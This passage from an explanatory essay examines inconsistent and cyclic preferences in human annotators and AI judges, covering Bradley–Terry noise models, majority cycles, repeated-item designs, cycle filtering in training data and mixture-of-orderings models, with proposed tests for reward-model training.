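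A developer who records the context must still decide how to use it. A user in a hurry should probably get the short response. But a response shouldn't score higher because it appeared on the left of the screen, so the developer should estimate that advantage and leave it out of the score, or randomise the positions. Other influences are impossible to record, such as whether an annotator happened to see a neutral reply about Kanye West as balanced or evasive. And if an annotator has no opinion, adding context to the prompt won't reveal one.

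### Whether a better noise model is enough

Defenders of current practice can reply that these are familiar statistical problems. A Bradley–Terry model can include the reliability of each annotator and the difficulty of each item, and random errors average out over a large dataset. These methods work fairly well when the errors are random. If 20% of answers are coin tosses, a response that would otherwise win 90% of its comparisons still wins 82%, and its lead in score shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. The 10% rate of random answers that Christiano and colleagues built into their model corrects for this kind of error.

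Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models exist, and that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. But they object that different kinds of instability need different remedies. A developer should discard answers that reflect no opinion, but should redesign questions whose wording determines the answer. They add that the errors in PluriHarms tend towards leniency, which a standard noise model handles badly. They reply to critics who blame inattention that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

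The point about remedies is stronger than the one about leniency. A richer model could include a term for each annotator's leniency, and a tendency to rate everything as less harmful would largely cancel out in a comparison. But if each annotator judges a pair only once, neither a richer noise model nor more answers can explain an even split. Averaging also does not remove any bias that most annotators share, such as the effect of wording on the reactor prompts.

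How much this affects the trained model is still unknown. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting answers by consistency would improve a reward model.

### Repeating items in training data

Repeating items would supply much of the missing evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, and at least 15 to 20 items per annotator, with at least 20 others in between. For 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The recommended number of repeats would measure the consistency of a whole dataset well but give only a rough estimate for each annotator. An annotator who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily score between 65% and 95% on 20 repeats.

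Developers should choose the repeats at random, since a sample selected for differing answers can't show how often answers differ. They could also change one feature in half of the repeats. If annotators reversed 15% of their choices when nothing changed and 25% when the responses swapped sides, the extra 10 percentage points would be an effect of order. The same design could test the wording of the instructions, the rating scale or the presence of a third response.

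A developer could test whether the instability harms training by training one reward model after removing the least consistent annotators and another after removing the same number at random, then comparing how well the two models predict new annotators' choices under varied conditions. If the first model predicted no better than the second, this kind of filtering would not be worth doing, even if many of the original answers did not reflect settled preferences.

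## Whether groups of annotators and AI judges produce cycles

The example of three annotators proves that a group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do, but it does not show that such cycles are common when many people judge many responses. AI judges raise a similar question, because a language model's repeated answers to the same comparison can behave like the votes of a group.

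### Why many responses make a cycle likely

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest theoretical reason to expect majority cycles. The paper proves that if no pair is tied, a reward model can score the majority's choice higher in every pair exactly when there is no majority cycle. Scoring the majority's choice higher is a much weaker requirement than fitting a Bradley–Terry model exactly.

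It is enough to look for cycles of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Then either C beats A, so A, B and C form a cycle, or A beats C, so A, C and D form a cycle. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

Liu and colleagues then assume that each labeller ranks all the responses, and that every ranking is equally likely. With three labellers and three responses, the chance of a majority cycle is 1 in 18. If 300 responses are split into 100 separate groups of three, the chance that no group forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. The chance of no cycle at all is even lower, because cycles can also include responses from different groups. With at least three labellers, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

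In a more realistic version, some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight λ. A labeller builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses, each with probability proportional to its weight. The exponential result still holds if all the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds.

However, this model of random rankings agrees with the Bradley–Terry model. A labeller drawn at random ranks the first of two responses above the second with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), which is Luce's formula. In a large enough population with unequal weights, majorities therefore follow the weights and form no cycle, so the cycles in the theorem come from the small number of labellers.

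For example, suppose responses A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, so A beats B and B beats C two times in three. Three labellers drawn at random form a majority cycle 2.5% of the time, but with 101 labellers the chance is below 0.1%. The three labellers' cycle is real if they are the only people whose preferences matter. If they are a sample of a chatbot's users, the cycle is sampling error, and a single score for each response would describe the users better than the three labellers' majority votes do.

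The bounds on the weights also matter. If quality has a limited range, adding responses produces more that are nearly equal in quality, such as slightly different wordings of one answer. Cycles form easily among these responses and are mostly harmless.

A cycle also need not involve the best responses. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats all three, with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%. They prove that, without ties, any set of responses divides in exactly one way into ranked groups, each of which is either a single response or a cycle. Every response in a higher group beats every response in a lower one, so a developer lacks a majority favourite only if the top group is a cycle. Under their assumptions, this also becomes the normal case as the number of responses grows, but more slowly than cycles in general do. With three labellers, quadrupling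 the number of responses roughly halves the chance of a majority favourite.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice labellers usually rank only a few responses and training stops before it converges. They leave open how much cycles distort a reward model's scores, which matters more to a developer than whether any cycle exists.

### Cycles in elections and surveys

If every ranking were equally likely, a large electorate choosing among three candidates would produce a majority cycle 8.8% of the time. Voters' rankings in real elections are far from random, and Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman found cycles in only 0.7% of the 883 three-candidate contests they extracted from ranked ballots. The figure was 0.4% in contests they constructed from American survey ratings of politicians. In 2014 Adrian Van Deemen reviewed published studies covering 265 elections and found 25 majority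 cycles, or about 9%. This is probably an overestimate, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains a cycle.

In 1948, the economist Duncan Black gave one reason for the difference. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that length in either direction. With an odd number of annotators, majority preferences then cannot form a cycle, however much the ideal lengths vary. Political candidates can often be ordered from left to right in a similar way. Chatbot responses that differ in accuracy, tone and length may not fit a single ordering, so election results are only a rough guide to how often annotators' majority preferences form cycles.

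No published study seems to report how often majority cycles occur in human judgements of chatbot responses. Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so they can't show what a majority prefers. The dataset that Jahan and colleagues assembled doesn't help much either. In the part taken from Reddit and Stack Exchange, an answer counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher vote score. Each answer has a single score at any moment, so preferences inferred from the scores at that moment cannot form a cycle.

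### How often AI judges choose in cycles

Researchers have measured cycles in AI judges much more often, since a judge can compare every pair at little cost. In an early study from 2025, Yi Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare chatbots with several baseline models and found that the ranking depended on the baseline. The three annotators' cycle shows how this can happen. Response C looks better than B when both are compared with A, A looks better than C when both are compared with B, and B looks better than A when both are compared with C. Xu and colleagues found more cycles when the responses were close in quality, and changing the prompt reduced the cycles only a little.

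Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on answers to questions that need a detailed explanation. They asked for each verdict three times and took the majority.

| Judge | Rate of transitivity violations | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 68.3% |

They give no human rate for comparison. They treat a set of three answers as untestable if the first two verdicts rule out a cycle, for example because B beat both A and C. If the percentages leave these sets out, a judge that chose at random would produce cycles in 50% of the rest. The three rates would then correspond to roughly 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all sets of three. The judge with the fewest cycles agreed with people only about one percentage point more often than the others, so consistency is a poor guide to accuracy here.

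*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) studied judges where inconsistency could do more harm. Three small open models compared homeless people's questionnaires to decide who was more vulnerable, or emergency patients' records to decide who should be seen first. Each model judged 40% of the possible pairs, and an algorithm combined the verdicts into a ranking. In the table, the first figure is the share of sets of three people that formed a cycle, calculated from the published consistency scores. The second is the share of pairs that two separate runs ranked in the same order.

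| People to rank | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 561 homeless young people | 2.1%, 96.2% | 3.7%, 94.4% | 4.0%, 96.2% |
| 698 homeless families | 3.4%, 94.0% | 4.6%, 94.2% | 5.2%, 96.5% |
| 500 emergency patients | 2.5%, 94.7% | 4.0%, 94.8% | 4.5%, 94.9% |

Qwen produced the most cycles in these three groups, but its rankings were also the most stable. An overall ranking can be stable despite cycles because it averages each person's results over many comparisons. The lowest rate in the study was Llama's 1.8% among 325 single adults. Even at that rate, comparing every pair would produce about 100,000 cycles, so the mere existence of a cycle is not very informative.

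These rates could arise without cyclic preferences. A judge that chose at random between the cases in 16% of the sets of three, and was consistent in the rest, would produce cycles in 4% of all sets. Since each pair appeared once per run, in random order, a tendency to favour whichever case came first could also produce cycles.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cycles stayed flat as they added people, whereas it fell towards zero in their Bradley–Terry simulation. They conclude that the models' errors lack the structure that Bradley–Terry assumes. But each item they added to the simulation extended the ranking, so most pairs ended up far apart and easy to judge. For the real data, they drew random subsets of the same people. Three people from a small subset were therefore, on average, as hard to rank as three from a large one, so the share would have stayed flat for any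 judge.

Several other studies have measured intransitivity in AI judges, including one from 2025 in which Victor Wang, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi compared ways of aggregating a judge's verdicts. Pokharel and colleagues conclude from this work that cycles are common, vary between models and tasks, and occur more often in weaker judges.

### Removing cycles from training data

If cycles are mistakes, a developer should remove them before training on an AI judge's verdicts. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *ELSPR*. They asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max to compare pairs of chatbot responses, showing it each pair in both orders, and counted a pair as tied if the verdict depended on the order. They then looked for groups of responses linked by a loop of wins and ties. By this measure, 68% of responses belonged to a non-transitive group.

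This figure is not comparable with the 2–6% above, because it counts responses instead of sets of three, and one loop can include many responses. It also counts some patterns that contain no cycle of strict preferences. For example, if A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, all three responses count as non-transitive. A judge could produce this pattern by failing to notice small differences.

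Yu and colleagues filtered the data by ranking the responses within each group by number of wins and dropping every verdict that disagreed with this order, which left about 80% of the data. Fine-tuning a smaller judge, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the filtered data reduced the share of responses in non-transitive groups from 64.3% to 50.5%. Agreement with human judgements rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

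The drop in non-transitivity is unsurprising, since the smaller judge was trained on verdicts that had already been made to fit a ranking. The small gain in human agreement is a better test of whether the discarded verdicts were wrong. It suggests that filtering did no harm on average, but is weak evidence that the cycles were an important source of error. Human annotators agree with one another only about 66% of the time on this benchmark, so many of the discarded verdicts may have been on comparisons with no clear right answer.

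### Several orderings inside one model

Chawla and colleagues offer a different explanation. Language models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many annotators. The researchers propose that a model behaves as if it had several consistent preference orderings and drew one for each answer. Pooling the answers can then produce cycles, as it does with the three annotators. The researchers make no claim about how this works inside the network.

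Seven open models compared pairs of items in four tasks. In the first three, they chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. In the fourth, taken from the Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars, they chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs, and each model judged every pair repeatedly, with four versions of the prompt and in both orders.

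Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single score for each item, plus independent noise, could explain the choices. Such a model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. They ranked the items by Borda score and, for every set of three in that order, measured how far the first item's win rate against the third fell short of the larger of the other two win rates. They then averaged these shortfalls. For comparison, they simulated 1,000 datasets in which the chance of winning depended only on the gap between two items' Borda scores, using the increasing curve that best fitted the data.

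The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. When the researchers fixed the prompt and the order, the real shortfalls were larger for all 28 combinations of model and task, so variation in prompt or order cannot explain the result. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

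The size of the effect varied widely. The typical excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, but only 0.02 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The simulation also uses an approximation that works best when the items' underlying scores are close together. An excess as small as Qwen's is therefore weak evidence against a single score, even though it is statistically significant.

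The second step was to fit a mixture of orderings. In this model, the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = Σₖ πₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(θₖ(i) − θₖ(j))]

Here πₖ is the chance of drawing ordering k, θₖ(i) is the score of item i in that ordering, and αₖ is the chance of a coin toss. Apart from the coin tosses, each ordering follows the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers summarise the weights π as an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

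| | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| People | 2.6 | | | |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly. The model allowed at most five orderings. In tests on simulated data, it recovered up to four orderings well but was less reliable with five, so the values near 5 are doubtful.

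The human figure of 2.6 comes from three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest tends to favor sparing children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. The second favors sparing doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. The ordering of Gemma 4, Google's newer model, resembles the largest human ordering and bears no relation to the third. A single ranking of the human votes would hide the minority's view, much as a reward model trained on pooled comparisons would.

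Chawla and colleagues tested whether the extra orderings were only fitting noise by hiding all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs and predicting them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry score. It improved most on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations.

### Different values or consistent mistakes

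The factual tasks make it hard to treat the orderings as values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. These are factual errors, not a disagreement worth preserving. Chawla and colleagues accept that the orderings reflect persistent confusion in factual tasks and different values in moral and aesthetic ones. But the fitted model looks the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the number of orderings which explanation is right.

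The mixture also doesn't explain some of the original evidence. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit produced only one ordering even though the earlier test had rejected a single score. These include OLMo on half-lives, which had one of the largest violations, at 7.7 percentage points. Either something other than a mixture caused these violations, or the test rejects single scores too easily.

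Missing preferences are another possible cause. The annotator who preferred A+ to A but could not rank either against B also violated strong stochastic transitivity when forced to choose. A mixture of two orderings, one with B first and one with B last, can reproduce those choices even though the annotator held neither ordering. Chawla and colleagues report that language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases or say they are picking at random, so some of the fitted orderings could also come from missing preferences.

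The data also can't show whether a model keeps the same ordering from one answer to the next. The mixture draws a new ordering for every comparison, so only the win rates for each pair affect the fit. As with individual people, cyclic preferences plus noise could produce the same win rates. Language models are easier to test, though, because they can answer thousands of times with no memory of earlier trials.

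### Tests that could decide between the explanations

Researchers could first add up the win rates around each loop of three. A sum clearly above 2 would rule out a mixture of consistent orderings for that loop. A lower sum would leave both explanations open.

Researchers could then ask for all three comparisons in one conversation. As with people, a judge that kept one ranking throughout would never produce a cycle within a conversation, but one that drew a new ranking for each comparison sometimes would. The judge might also stay consistent because the conversation includes its earlier answers, so researchers should compare this with a version that asks for all the verdicts at once. They could also name a criterion, such as "protect the young" or "protect those who obey the law". If each criterion produced a stable ordering, and mixing the two reproduced the original win rates, the case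 for several sets of values would be much stronger.

To decide how training should treat cycles, researchers could compare how well different reward models predict new human choices. They could train one model on all of an AI judge's verdicts, a second on the data without the cyclic verdicts, and a third on data with the same number of verdicts removed at random. A fourth could learn several sets of scores. If the cycles are mistakes, the second model should predict better than the third. If they reflect different values, the fourth should predict best, provided it can learn which set of scores suits which person.

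Measuring majority cycles among people would take many more labels per pair than developers usually collect. About 70 people per pair would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-thirds majority, but a 55% majority would require about 800 for the same chance. At a dollar or more per comparison, testing three responses for a cycle that weak would cost at least $2,400. Cycles as strong as the three annotators' would cost far less to detect and would distort a reward model most.
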